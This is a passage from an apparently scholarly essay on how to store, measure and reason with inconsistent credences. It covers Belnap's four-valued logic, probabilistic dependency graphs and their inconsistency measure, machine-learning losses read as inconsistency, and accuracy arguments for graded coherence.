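One of Richardson's examples is regularization, which prevents a model from fitting its training data too closely by adding a preference for certain answers. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times out of ten. From the data alone, a learner would estimate the probability of heads at 0.9. If it also has a preference for 0.5, weighted as ten more flips with five heads, its estimate becomes (9 + 5)/20 = 0.7. Richardson sees the preference and the data as inconsistent with each other, and notes that the learner changes neither. The result is a more robust learning process.

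A Bayesian can describe the same calculation without inconsistency. The preference is a prior distribution over the coin's possible biases, the flips are evidence, and 0.7 is the probability of heads after an ordinary update. So regularization is weak evidence that learners need inconsistent beliefs.

Variational autoencoders are a better example. Each has two neural networks, an encoder that compresses data such as photographs into short codes and a decoder that turns codes back into photographs. The encoder gives probabilities for codes given a photograph, and the decoder gives probabilities for photographs given a code. Usually no joint distribution fits both networks exactly. Training reduces the mismatch but may not eliminate it.

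Engineers tend to describe the encoder as an approximation to the answer that would be consistent with the decoder. Richardson asks why they keep such an unrealistic standard. He would instead call the encoder and decoder together a "(possibly) inconsistent belief state".

The system does useful work before its parts agree, so it can learn without immediate repair. But training reduces the mismatch by adjusting the two networks' parameters without changing their design. That is closer to correcting wrong numbers than to discovering that jade is two minerals, so it lends little support to the idea that recorded conflicts reveal deep errors.

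### True, false, both or neither

Logicians had worked on a simpler form of the problem long before PDGs. Belnap (1977), in *How a Computer Should Think*, considered a computer that answers questions using information from several sources, some of which may be mistaken. For each claim, the computer stores one of four values:

| Value | What the sources have said |
|---|---|
| True | At least one has affirmed the claim, and none has denied it |
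| False | At least one has denied the claim, and none has affirmed it |
| Both | At least one has affirmed it, and at least one has denied it |
| None | No source has affirmed or denied it |

"Both" means that the sources disagree, not that the claim is true and false at once. The scheme thus separates conflict from ignorance, which a single credence of 0.5 does not do. Hunter and Konieczny explain why this matters to someone using a database. "A is true" and "A seems to be true, but there is a conflict about it" give the user different information, and a database that resolves all its conflicts can give only the first answer.

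Belnap's values also come with rules for combining claims. The computer marks "A or B" as true if it has marked either part true, and as false if it has marked both parts false. A claim can be marked both true and false. These rules prevent a single contradiction from implying every claim.

Suppose the sources have said that it is raining, that it is not raining, and that the moon is not made of cheese. "It is raining or the moon is made of cheese" gets a "true" mark because "it is raining" has one. "It is not raining" also has a "true" mark, so in classical logic it would follow that the moon is made of cheese. This doesn't follow under Belnap's rules, because the conflict about the rain leaves the claim about the moon with only a "false" mark.

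Belnap's rules provide this protection by blocking a step that is often useful. Someone who knows that the keys are in the kitchen or the car, and not in the kitchen, normally concludes that they are in the car. Hunter and Nuseibeh use a logic that keeps this inference and instead restricts adding an arbitrary "or" to a statement. A program may do this only as the last step of an argument, so it can never use "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese" as a premise.

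Belnap's rules and Hunter and Nuseibeh's each give a principle for deciding which inferences are still safe, although they don't permit the same ones. In the abstract of *How a Computer Should Think*, Belnap proposes only that his logic "should sometimes be used".

Scientists have managed without a formal logic of this kind. According to Meheus, the physicist Rudolf Clausius rejected one derivation and accepted another, although both argued against a hypothesis by deriving a contradiction from it. Such proofs need care when the background information is inconsistent, because the contradiction may come from the background and not from the hypothesis. Meheus finds that scientists in this position look for a consistent replacement, but do not remove parts of a theory until they have good grounds for a particular repair.

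Four values record conflict only crudely. If ninety reliable sources affirm a claim and one careless source denies it, the computer stores "both", just as it would if the sources were evenly split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* adds that the scheme suits an isolated computer whose sources report only "true" or "false". If several such computers report to a server, one may report "true" and another "both", so the server's logic needs more than four values. The four possible reports can be combined in 2⁴ = 16 ways.

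### Conflict as a reason to act

Gabbay and Hunter (1991), in *Making inconsistency respectable*, considered what a system should do about a contradiction as well as what it may infer from one. They argued that an inconsistency can be useful to people who know how to act when it appears. Hunter and Nuseibeh later used rules of the form "inconsistency implies action", and stressed that the action does not have to remove the inconsistency.

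Hunter and Konieczny give the example of a taxpayer who reports having six children on one form and none on another. Deleting one form would make the tax office's database consistent, but it would also remove possible evidence of fraud, so the office does better to keep both and investigate. Bertossi, Hunter and Schaub (2004), whose collection of papers Richardson cites, argue more generally that real-world information is normally inconsistent and that systems should therefore use inconsistency instead of always rejecting it.

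These examples support recording a conflict and perhaps delaying its repair, but not acting as if both sides were true. For example, the tax office should not calculate one allowance for six children and another for none, then pay whichever its software finds first.

### Reasoning from both beliefs

Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, goes further and argues that people can sometimes reason well from beliefs they know to be inconsistent. The main example, from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, is a smoker who has resolved to quit for the fourth time. Past failures support the belief that the smoker will smoke again. But someone who plans to quit has to believe they will succeed, so the smoker also needs to believe that they will not smoke again.

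Johnston thinks the smoker should hold both beliefs. A smoker who believed only that they would probably fail would have no reason to resolve to quit, and one who believed only that they would succeed would be ignoring the evidence. When the smoker is deciding whether to make an expensive bet with a friend on not smoking for the next month, both their history of failure and their control over their own actions are relevant.

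Some philosophers accept that a person may have both beliefs, but place them in separate "fragments" of the mind and hold that the person uses only one fragment at a time. Each fragment is consistent, but the fragments may disagree with each other. Johnston objects that the smoker would then ignore half of what matters in every decision, and argues that it is sometimes better to use two fragments at once.

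Johnston defends keeping conflicting beliefs only when they come from different ways of reasoning, such as predicting one's behaviour from past evidence and deciding what to do. Someone who finds two incompatible figures in their own tax records has made a mistake and must find it before going on. But the tax office may learn more by keeping the two incompatible forms. Johnston also admits that reasoning with conflicting beliefs takes extra effort and can be paralysing.

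In *Inconsistency, Rationality and Relativism*, Pinto supports a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that the main fault of inconsistent beliefs is that at least one of them is false. This need not be serious, because what finally matters is whether keeping the beliefs helps or hinders the search for truth. He describes two cases in which it is best to keep beliefs one knows to be inconsistent.

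Johnston is concerned mainly with full beliefs, and doubts that intermediate credences would suit the smoker's evidence or help the smoker decide. But they seem able to do both. The smoker might have a credence of 0.6 in smoking this month without the bet and 0.3 with it. These credences are consistent, can reflect both the past failures and the effect of a new incentive, and are what the smoker needs to judge whether the bet is worth making. They leave out the smoker's commitment to quitting, but that may be an intention rather than a belief. The example is therefore a stronger case for inconsistent full beliefs than for inconsistent credences.

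### Beliefs or a log

The tax office believes that the taxpayer submitted two forms, which is true. It does not believe that the taxpayer has both six children and none. The collector's numbers may also be records of what each dealer said. It is true that the first dealer said 0.95 and that the second said 0.05, and the collector can be certain of both without any inconsistency. Belnap's four values also record what sources have said.

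If the recorded numbers are only a log, the arguments for consistency do not count against keeping them. No bookmaker can exploit the collector for remembering two conversations, and the collector's beliefs about those conversations are perfectly accurate. But recording conflict is then ordinary record keeping, which Joyce or de Finetti could also recommend. The collector still needs a credence about the density of the next piece of jade, and that credence can be consistent with all the others even if the logged numbers conflict.

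If the numbers are beliefs, Richardson's position is more controversial. The credences of 0.95 and 0.05 in the same claim have a total Brier score of 0.905 whether the claim is true or false. Replacing both with 0.5 would lower the total to 0.5 in either case. The collector would have to accept this inaccuracy to keep the clue about the two minerals, although a log would preserve the same clue without it.

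One way to decide between the two readings is to look at how the agent uses the numbers. Johnston says that the core functions of beliefs are to represent the world and to guide action. A recorded 0.95 serves at most the first function if the collector never uses it by itself to make a prediction or set a price. Richardson and Halpern show how to derive the joint distribution that best fits all the recorded numbers. If the agent acts on this distribution, the distribution is the better candidate for what the agent believes, and the recorded numbers look more like the evidence for it.

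But some of the numbers don't fit in a log of what sources said. Grok herself concluded that there was a 0.92 probability that "floomp" meant gun, and she still thinks so when she notices the conflict. People also go on believing things long after they have forgotten where they heard them. Richardson and Halpern's system attaches a confidence weight to each number to express how reliable the agent considers it, a judgement that a bare log of other people's statements doesn't contain.

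An agent could treat itself as one more unreliable source, and its hunches and half-remembered facts as that source's reports. It would then have to estimate how often its hunches are wrong and whether several of them come from the same misunderstanding. Grok has little basis for either estimate when she first connects floomps with guns. Richardson's proposal is most useful for a number like her 0.92, because she can record it beside the 0.95 without first deciding how far to trust herself.

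## How conflicting beliefs can be stored and their conflict measured

Grok can enter her 0.95, 0.1 and 0.92 in a probabilistic dependency graph (PDG) without choosing among them. The graph has a node for each variable, here the legal status of guns and the legal status of floomps. An arrow from one variable to another carries a probability distribution over the second for each value of the first. The arrow from floomps to guns carries her 0.92. Her other two probabilities aren't conditional on another variable, so their arrows start from a dummy variable with only one possible value.

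Two arrows now point to guns, and several can even connect the same two variables. Richardson and Halpern use two such arrows for the cancer risk of tanning beds, one with the mother's figures and one with the study's. An arrow can also start from several variables, so a PDG can hold every table that a Bayesian network can.

Each arrow has a confidence weight, β, that represents how much the agent trusts the arrow's table. The weight is usually 1, and a table with weight 0 has no effect.

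### From separate tables to one measure

To measure how well a joint distribution μ fits the whole graph, Richardson and Halpern define its incompatibility as

Inc(μ) = Σ β_L × E_x [ D( μ(Y | x) ‖ p_L(Y | x) ) ].

The sum runs over the arrows. For an arrow L from X to Y, p_L is the table on the arrow, and D is the relative entropy between the probabilities μ gives Y and those in p_L. E_x averages D over the values of X, weighted by their probabilities under μ.

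The best-fit distribution is the joint distribution with the smallest incompatibility, and that smallest value is the degree of inconsistency. If all the weights are positive, the degree of inconsistency is zero exactly when some joint distribution matches every table.

In coding, the relative entropy D(μ ‖ p) is the average space wasted per outcome when a code is designed for p but the outcomes follow μ. An efficient code uses short strings for common outcomes and long strings for rare ones, so designing it for the wrong frequencies wastes space. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

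### Two sources that disagree

Suppose two equally trusted sources give a yes-or-no variable X probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The graph has two arrows pointing to X, each with weight 1. The table shows, in nats, how badly several candidate probabilities fit the two sources.

| Candidate probability of X | Misfit with 0.9 | Misfit with 0.3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
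| 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The best fit is about 0.66, and the degree of inconsistency is about 0.49 nats. Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, gives a formula that makes trial and error unnecessary. If the sources' distributions p and q have weights r and s, the degree of inconsistency is

−(r + s) log Σ ( p(x)^r q(x)^s )^(1/(r+s)).

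With equal weights, the expression inside the sum is a geometric mean, equal to √(0.9 × 0.3), or about 0.520, for "yes" and √(0.1 × 0.7), or about 0.265, for "no". These add up to about 0.784, so the best fit is 0.520/0.784, or 0.66, and the inconsistency is −2 log 0.784, or 0.49. The best fit is higher than the ordinary average of 0.6 because the first source gives odds of 9 to 1 for X, while the second gives odds of only 7 to 3 against it.

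Suppose instead that both sources had given 0.66. The best fit would be the same, but the inconsistency would be zero. An agent that kept only the best fit could not distinguish the two cases, just as nobody could recover the original credences from the repaired pair of 0.25 and 0.75. Storing the inconsistency as well preserves the difference. Richardson and Halpern stress that the best-fit distribution leaves out important information in the graph.

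Because the candidate distribution comes first in the formula, its misfit is infinite if it gives any probability to something that a source has ruled out. If a source gives X a probability of 0, the best-fitting candidate must do the same, however small the source's positive weight. If another source gives X a probability of 1, every candidate has an infinite misfit. Confidence weights don't protect against a source that is wrongly certain, so an agent using a PDG has good reason to enter 0.999 instead of 1.

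### What a confidence weight means

Changing the weights moves the best fit and the degree of inconsistency in different ways.

| Weight on 0.9 | Weight on 0.3 | Best fit | Inconsistency (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 1 | ½ | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The best fit depends only on the ratio of the sources' weights, so doubling the trust in the first source changes it in the same way as halving the trust in the second. But doubling increases the inconsistency while halving reduces it, because a disagreement between two trusted sources is a bigger problem than one between a trusted source and a doubtful one. Doubling every weight would double the inconsistency, so two agents can compare their totals only if they measure confidence in the same units.

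The last row shows when each version of relative entropy applies. The distribution the agent refuses to change comes first. If the agent has unlimited confidence in the 0.9, the inconsistency is D(0.9 ‖ 0.3), or 0.79. If it has unlimited confidence in the 0.3 instead, the inconsistency is D(0.3 ‖ 0.9), or 1.03.

In his dissertation, Richardson suggests a way to choose the unit of weight. The agent imagines Bob, who is worth listening to but far from infallible, and gives his word a weight of 1. The weight of any other piece of information is the number of times the agent would have to hear it independently from people like Bob to trust it as much. An arrow of weight 2 is equivalent to two identical arrows of weight 1. A claim can also have a weight of −1, which means that the agent distrusts it but would become neutral about it after hearing it once from someone like Bob.

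Two people who repeat the same newspaper article aren't independent sources, so they shouldn't count twice. Machine learning has a similar problem. Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, points out that a neural network effectively treats the number of copies of an example in its training data as confidence in that example. Engineers often don't intend this, which is one reason to remove duplicates.

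*Learning with Confidence* also distinguishes this kind of confidence from probability and from statistical accuracy. If an untrusted stranger tells someone something they already believe, the claim has a high probability but the stranger's report deserves little weight. A company that wants to make its hiring less discriminatory may have perfectly accurate records of its past decisions and still have good reason to give them little weight when it trains a program to screen applicants.

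The agent must therefore choose the weights by judgement. The collector with two jade dealers has no basis for preferring either, so could only weight them equally. The best fit would then be precise, but its precision would come from the formula, not from anything the collector knows about the dealers.

### When many distributions fit

Many joint distributions match the two credences that Grok had before her traumatic experience, and incompatibility alone can't choose among them.

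Richardson and Halpern add a structural term for this purpose. It compares the information needed to describe a complete outcome, such as "guns illegal, floomps legal", with the information needed to describe each arrow's target separately, given the arrow's source. If the separate descriptions take more information, the variables are correlated in a way that the arrows don't explain, and the distribution gets a worse score. Grok had no arrow between floomps and guns, so the term favours treating them as independent. The probability that both are illegal is then 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095.

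The parameter γ controls how much the structural term counts. The best-fit distribution is the limit as γ shrinks towards zero, where the structure only breaks ties between distributions that match the numbers equally well. Richardson and Halpern prove that exactly one distribution remains. If the graph represents a Bayesian network, that distribution is the network's own.

Each arrow has a second weight for this structural claim, separate from the confidence in its numbers. The distinction matters when an agent combines two graphs, because two arrows from X to Y can represent two mechanisms by which X affects Y or two reports about one mechanism. Richardson warns that simply joining the graphs treats the arrows as two mechanisms, so whoever combines the graphs has to decide whether to merge the arrows.

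### Two sources that agree

A factor graph, an older and widely used kind of model, combines probabilities by multiplying them. Richardson and Halpern consider two sources that both give X a probability of 0.7. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for X and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 against it. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives X a probability of 0.49/0.58, or about 0.845. In a probabilistic dependency graph (PDG), the best fit is 0.7 and the inconsistency is zero, which is the result Richardson and Halpern would hope for when the sources agree.

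Whether 0.7 is the better answer depends on what the sources are reporting. If two weather services look at the same satellite data and both say 0.7, their agreement is no reason to raise the estimate to 0.85. But the traveller with two independent watches, each right with probability 0.9, should be about 99 per cent sure of the time when they agree. Multiplying gives this answer (0.81/0.82), whereas two arrows of 0.9 pointing to the time give a best fit of only 0.9.

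The traveller can get the right answer from a PDG by giving each watch's reading its own variable, with an arrow from the true time to the reading, as in a Bayesian network. An arrow of 0.7 pointing directly to X represents an opinion that X has a probability of 0.7, not a new piece of evidence that favours X by 7 to 3. Someone who confuses the two will combine agreeing sources wrongly, and the degree of inconsistency will not reveal the mistake because it is zero.

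A PDG reproduces the factor graph's answer if γ is set to 1, so that the structural term counts as much as the numbers. The two arrows then count as two separate mechanisms that each determine X, which favours distributions that make X more certain. The minimum score no longer measures only conflict, since it is −log 0.58, or about 0.54, even though the sources agree completely.

### Why more beliefs cannot mean less inconsistency

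*Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* proves that adding an arrow to a PDG or raising a weight never lowers the PDG's degree of inconsistency. With non-negative weights, a new arrow adds a misfit of zero or more to every candidate distribution's score, so the lowest score, which is the degree of inconsistency, can't fall.

If two sources give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, adding a third that agrees with the best fit leaves the inconsistency at 0.49. Adding a third that says 0.9 raises it to 0.61, as would doubling the weight of the source that already says 0.9. The new source may make it easier to decide whom to believe, but it does not cancel the original disagreement. The inconsistency falls only when the agent removes an arrow, changes a table or lowers a weight.

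This is sensible for a measure of conflict, but it makes the measure a poor goal by itself. An agent could reach zero by forgetting everything it knows or by giving every arrow a weight of 0. A low total is a good sign only if the agent has kept the information it had reason to trust.

### Training losses as inconsistency

The degree of inconsistency measures conflict between beliefs, but when one of the beliefs is the truth, it also measures the accuracy of the others. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8, and it rains. Adding the observation as an arrow with probability 1 forces the best-fitting probability of rain to 1, and the inconsistency is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. If it stays dry, the inconsistency is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. This is the logarithmic score, or surprisal, and minimizing it is probably the most common way to train models that generate data.

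Richardson shows that many other losses, the quantities that machine learning systems are trained to reduce, arise in the same way. For a classifier, the graph contains its predictions and the training data, with unlimited confidence in the data. The graph's inconsistency is the standard cross-entropy loss minus a constant that the classifier can't affect. Squared error comes from a graph in which the predictions and the labels both have normally distributed noise. In regularization, which adds a preference for some answers over others, the strength of that preference is its confidence weight.

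The variational autoencoder is the most striking case, because its loss is hard to motivate in other ways. The graph contains the encoder, the decoder, one photograph and a starting distribution over the codes, with unlimited confidence in the encoder. The graph's degree of inconsistency is exactly the loss engineers use. They also use a variant that weights part of the loss differently, which corresponds to changing the confidence in the starting distribution.

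Richardson concludes that engineers should choose a model of their situation and derive the loss from it. One of his examples is a predictor trained on partly corrupted data and an imperfect simulation. Multiplying the probabilities from the two sources would make the predictor overconfident whenever the sources agree, for the same reason that the factor graph turns 0.7 into 0.85. Using the inconsistency as the loss avoids this overconfidence.

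Richardson shows that almost any loss can be written as an inconsistency, which makes it less impressive that the common losses can be. For any cost function c, one can add an artificial variable that is true with probability e^(−c(x)), insist that it is true, and recover the average cost as the inconsistency. He regards such constructions as questionable modelling. The evidence for his measure is that the common losses come from graphs an engineer might have drawn anyway.

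These results support the measure more than they support tolerating conflict. Ordinary training places unlimited confidence in the data, so the system always repairs a conflict by changing its predictions, never by reducing confidence in the data.

### What the calculation costs

The formula for two sources takes a few seconds to calculate by hand, but the general problem is much harder. Richardson, Halpern and De Sa (2023) prove in *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* that deciding whether any distribution fits all the tables in a PDG is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Calculating the degree of inconsistency, even approximately, is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to such problems.

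The difficulty depends on the shape of the graph. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. To find it, one sorts the variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree, keeping the largest cluster as small as possible. The treewidth is one less than the size of that cluster. A chain in which each variable has an arrow only to the next has a treewidth of 1.

Richardson and colleagues' method finds the degree of inconsistency and the best-fit distribution in polynomial time if the graph's treewidth stays below a fixed limit. The bound on its running time grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of variables and arrows, so doubling both multiplies the bound by about 16. With yes-or-no variables, raising the treewidth by 1 also multiplies it by 16. In tests on random graphs with at most 10 variables and 15 arrows, the method was more accurate than general-purpose optimizers,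 and it was also faster on the smallest graphs.

Bayesian networks have similar limits when answering questions, and can do so quickly when their treewidth is low. But their builders never have to calculate whether a network is consistent. An agent with a large PDG of high treewidth might hold a serious conflict and be unable to measure it, although it could still check small parts of the graph, as local inconsistency resolution does.

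Richardson and colleagues also show that measuring inconsistency is closely related to answering questions. To find the probability of X, an agent can add a guess as a new arrow and adjust it to minimize the total inconsistency. With sources at 0.9 and 0.3, a guess of 0.66 leaves the total at 0.49, and any other guess raises it. A program that could measure inconsistency quickly could therefore answer questions quickly.

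### Where the conflict lies

The same total inconsistency can come from one large disagreement or many small ones. A single disagreement between 0.9 and 0.3 has an inconsistency of 0.49 nats. The mother's 15 per cent and the study's 10 per cent, with equal weights, have an inconsistency of only about 0.006 nats, but 84 unrelated disagreements of that size would have the same total. The small disagreements may be only ordinary noise, while the large one deserves investigation.

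Breaking the total down by arrow distinguishes these cases. Richardson and colleagues prove that distributions that fit a graph equally well all give the same conditional probabilities along every arrow with a positive weight, so each arrow has a definite share of the misfit.

Grok's three beliefs, equally weighted, have a degree of inconsistency of 1.02 nats. In the best fit, guns are illegal with probability 0.66 and floomps are illegal with probability 0.37. The table shows each belief's share of the misfit now, and what that share would be if Grok looked up the law on guns and added the answer with unlimited confidence. Totals may differ slightly from the sums due to rounding.

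| Grok's belief | Now | If guns are illegal | If guns are legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns are illegal (0.95) | 0.41 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Floomps are illegal (0.1) | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| They have the same status (0.92) | 0.35 | 1.16 | 0.11 |
| Total | 1.02 | 1.86 | 3.17 |

Before she checks whether guns are legal, the misfit is spread over all three beliefs, and the largest share belongs to a number that may well be correct. Checking necessarily raises the total misfit but makes the shares more useful. If guns are legal, almost all the misfit is in what she read. If guns are illegal, what she read was right and the problem is in the other two beliefs, but the shares don't show whether floomps are illegal after all or "floomp" doesn't mean gun.

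Grok could also remove one belief at a time and recalculate the total. Removing either the 0.95 or the 0.92 reduces it to zero, while removing the 0.1 for floomps reduces it to about 0.004. In that last case, the remaining beliefs are still inconsistent because 0.95 is slightly above the limit of 0.92, but a yes-or-no test would give them the same result as the original set.

In *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases*, Thimm (2009) set out to identify the statements responsible for a conflict. A probabilistic knowledge base is a list of statements such as "if B, then A with probability 0.6", often from several experts. Thimm's basic measure is the smallest total change to the stated probabilities that makes them consistent. If two sources assign the same statement probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the measure is 0.6. Moving both to any single value from 0.3 to 0.9 requires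 the same total change, so the measure gives no reason to prefer one compromise over another.

One of Thimm's examples has four statements. A has probability 0.8 if B is false, A has probability 0.6 if B is true, B has probability 0.5, and A has probability 0.2. The first three imply that A has probability 0.7, which differs from the fourth by 0.5, so the measure is 0.5. Changing the 0.2 to 0.7 is one way to restore consistency.

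The smallest change isn't always the right one. For Grok, it is lowering the probability for guns from 0.95 to 0.164, a change of 0.786. That repair worsens her Brier score if guns and floomps are both illegal.

Thimm therefore also calculates how much each statement contributes to the inconsistency, using the Shapley value from game theory. The method adds the statements to an empty list in every possible order and records how much the inconsistency rises with each addition. A statement's share is the average rise it causes over all the orders. In the example, where the total inconsistency is 0.5, the unconditional probability of 0.2 for A has the largest share, 0.183, and the probability of 0.5 for B has the smallest, 0.05. Thimm intends the shares to help an engineer decide where to start restoring consistency.

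The shares measure how much each statement contributes to the conflict, not how likely it is to be false. Thimm gives another example in which B is certain, A is certain if B is true, and A has probability 0. Each statement gets a third of the conflict, although correcting any one of them would remove it. Applying the same method to Grok's PDG gives each of her beliefs about 0.34 nats. To tell which one is wrong, she needs information from outside the graph, such as the text of the law or a reason to distrust one of her sources.

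Sources can conflict even when none of them is wrong. The two jade dealers, at 0.95 and 0.05, have a degree of inconsistency of 1.66 nats and a best fit of 0.5. Any method that divides the inconsistency between the sources and treats them alike will assign half to each dealer, yet both may be right about the stones they sell. The collector needs a new variable for the type of mineral, with an arrow from it to density. The inconsistency of 1.66 nats is a good reason to look for a missing variable, but the collector can't tell which variable is missing from either the total or the shares.

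## Inconsistency as a defect that comes in degrees

An agent with credences of 0.2 in E and 0.7 in not-E is slightly inconsistent, and the collector with two jade dealers is seriously so. The standard arguments for consistency apply equally to both, since a bookmaker can exploit either one and each could have other credences that would be more accurate whatever the facts are.

In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), De Bona and Staffel accept that people can't be perfectly consistent, but argue that less inconsistency can still be better than more. The philosopher Lyle Zynda had earlier compared consistency to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No lathe produces a perfect cylinder, but a part that comes closer to one works better.

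The comparison holds only if coming closer to consistency also brings some benefit. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, which Konek discusses at length, Staffel looks for a benefit that consistent credences have in full and inconsistent ones gain more of as they approach consistency. She proposes two: accuracy and protection from guaranteed betting losses.

### Distance and betting losses

The simplest measure of inconsistency is Thimm's, the smallest total change that makes the credences consistent. It is 0.1 for the agent with credences of 0.2 and 0.7, and 0.6 for Joshua, whose credences in heads and tails are both 0.2. Mathematicians call this total the Manhattan distance.

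De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, explain that the Manhattan distance, in dollars, is also the largest loss a bookmaker can guarantee if no bet has a stake of more than a dollar. The agent can lose ten cents. Joshua can lose 60, because he would sell bets on heads and tails for 20 cents each and then have to pay out a dollar on one of them.

One half of this result follows from the fact that bets at consistent prices never guarantee a loss. A guaranteed loss can therefore come only from the differences between the agent's prices and consistent ones, and with stakes of at most a dollar, it can't exceed the total of those differences. De Bona and Marcelo Finger proved the other half in 2015, that there is always a set of bets whose guaranteed loss equals this limit.

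Without a limit on stakes, the bookmaker could double the loss by doubling every bet. Dividing the loss by the total stakes would also prevent this, but the result may not change when the agent has a second conflict. Suppose the agent also has credences of 0.2 in F and 0.7 in not-F, where F has nothing to do with E. The guaranteed loss doubles from 10 cents to 20, and the total stakes double from two dollars to four, so the ratio stays at 5 per cent. Staffel prefers a limit on each bet because the measured loss then increases with the second conflict.

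Other distances can rank the same credences differently. Suppose one claim-and-negation pair has credences that add up to 0.7, and four unrelated pairs each add up to 0.9. The Manhattan distances are 0.3 for the single pair and 0.4 for the four pairs together, so the four small conflicts are worse. Squaring each change before adding gives 0.045 and 0.02, so the single large conflict is worse. The degree of inconsistency of a PDG is another measure. Which credences count as "less inconsistent" therefore depends on the measure chosen.

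### What the accuracy theorem guarantees

To assess accuracy, De Bona and Staffel choose a distance measure that matches the accuracy measure. For the Brier score, the matching distance is the sum of the squared changes in the credences. They prove that any step along the straight line from an agent's credences to the nearest consistent ones makes the credences less inconsistent and, whatever the truth turns out to be, more accurate. The theorem covers accuracy measures that are continuous, strictly proper and convex, and that add up the scores of the separate credences. A measure is convex if a compromise between two credences never scores worse than the average of their scores.

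The table applies several changes to the agent's credences. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Change | Credences in E and not-E | Guaranteed loss | Score if E is true | Score if E is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 and 0.70 | 10 cents | 1.130 | 0.130 |
| Halfway to the nearest consistent pair | 0.225 and 0.725 | 5 cents | 1.126 | 0.126 |
| All the way | 0.25 and 0.75 | None | 1.125 | 0.125 |
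| Raise only the credence in E | 0.30 and 0.70 | None | 0.980 | 0.180 |
| Multiply both by 10/9 | 0.222 and 0.778 | None | 1.210 | 0.099 |

The half step brings three quarters of the guaranteed gain in accuracy and halves the guaranteed loss, so agents that can't become fully consistent can still benefit. In general, moving some fraction of the way towards any consistent credences cuts the Manhattan distance by at least that fraction, so moving straight towards the nearest ones brings both of Staffel's benefits.

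The last two changes remove the inconsistency completely but don't guarantee better accuracy. Keeping the 0.70 and raising the other credence to 0.30 worsens the score from 0.13 to 0.18 if E is false. Multiplying both credences by the same number, the usual way statisticians make probabilities add up to 1, worsens the score if E is true. De Bona and Staffel describe two claims, that accuracy is better and that consistency is better, as "compatible, although not equivalent".

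### Whether less inconsistency is better in general

The theorem compares an agent's credences only with those on one line, so it doesn't cover a comparison between the agent with 0.2 in E and 0.7 in not-E and a second agent with 0.2 in both. The second agent seems to have made a much bigger mistake, but it scores 0.68 whether or not E is true. That is better than the first agent's 1.13 if E is true and worse than its 0.13 if E is false. Neither pair of credences dominates the other, and extending the theorem to more lines wouldn't change that.

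A stronger link between distance and accuracy does cover this case. The matched distance equals the largest guaranteed improvement in accuracy that an agent missed, which is 0.005 for the first agent and 0.18 for the second.

The first agent can't be sure of improving by more than 0.005. Suppose that E has a chance of 0.25. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, credences of 0.25 in E and 0.75 in its negation have the best possible expected score, which is 0.005 better than the agent's. Credences that beat the agent's by more than 0.005 whether or not E is true would have an even better expected score, which is impossible. The same reasoning works for every continuous, strictly proper measure that adds up separate scores, even if it isn't convex.

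This lets us interpret every comparison of distances in terms of accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the agent with the smaller distance is better. That conclusion requires a further principle, that it is better to miss a smaller guaranteed gain in accuracy than a larger one. Similarly, someone who turns down a free $90 seems to choose worse than someone who turns down a free dollar, even if the first person ends up richer.

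The principle is plausible if it concerns only this one fault. Suppose E is that a coin with a 0.2 chance of heads will land heads. Someone with credences of 0.9 in E and 0.1 in its negation is consistent, and no other credences are guaranteed to be more accurate, but their expected Brier score is 1.30. The agent with 0.2 and 0.7 has a better expected score, 0.33. So an agent's distance from consistency measures how much it could still improve its credences without looking at any evidence, not how well it has used the evidence it has.

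The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Accuracy and Coherence*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, that beyond some point, changes in reasoning that raise people's expected accuracy often also raise their expected inconsistency. This is compatible with the theorem. More accurate and less inconsistent credences always exist, but an agent with limited time may do better gathering evidence than looking for them.

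### Whether betting losses measure good decisions

Konek accepts accuracy as a benefit but doubts that guaranteed betting losses show how well credences guide action. A conspiracy theorist and an expert forecaster may both be perfectly consistent, so that neither is exposed to a guaranteed loss, but the forecaster will make better decisions. An inconsistent agent's credences can even guide action better than a consistent agent's. If a coin has a 0.2 chance of heads, credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails allow a small guaranteed loss, while credences of 0.5 in each allow none. But the inconsistent credences are closer to the chances of both heads and tails, so their expected results are at least as good in every choice between two options.

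Konek instead proposes measuring how far an agent's choices fall short of the best available ones, averaged over the decisions it might face. Suppose a shop sells tickets that pay a dollar if E is true, and the price is equally likely to be anything from nothing to a dollar. An agent with credence x in E buys whenever the price is below x. If E is true, the agent misses an average profit of (1 − x)²/2 by not buying at higher prices. If E is false, it loses an average of x²/2 on tickets that pay nothing. In each case, the average shortfall is half the Brier score.

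So if prices are evenly spread, any change that guarantees a better Brier score also guarantees better decisions on average. Other spreads lead to other measures. For example, giving much more weight to prices near zero or a dollar leads to the logarithmic score. Konek proves that every measure of this kind is strictly proper under weak assumptions, so inconsistent credences are always needlessly bad guides to action.

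The right measure for accuracy may differ from the right measure for decisions, and the two may then require different repairs. Konek proves that one small step can guarantee improvement on both if the measures are similar enough, though only for credences in a single claim and its negation. The Brier score is similar enough to both the logarithmic and the spherical scores, but Pettigrew's example of Phil shows that those two are not similar enough to each other.

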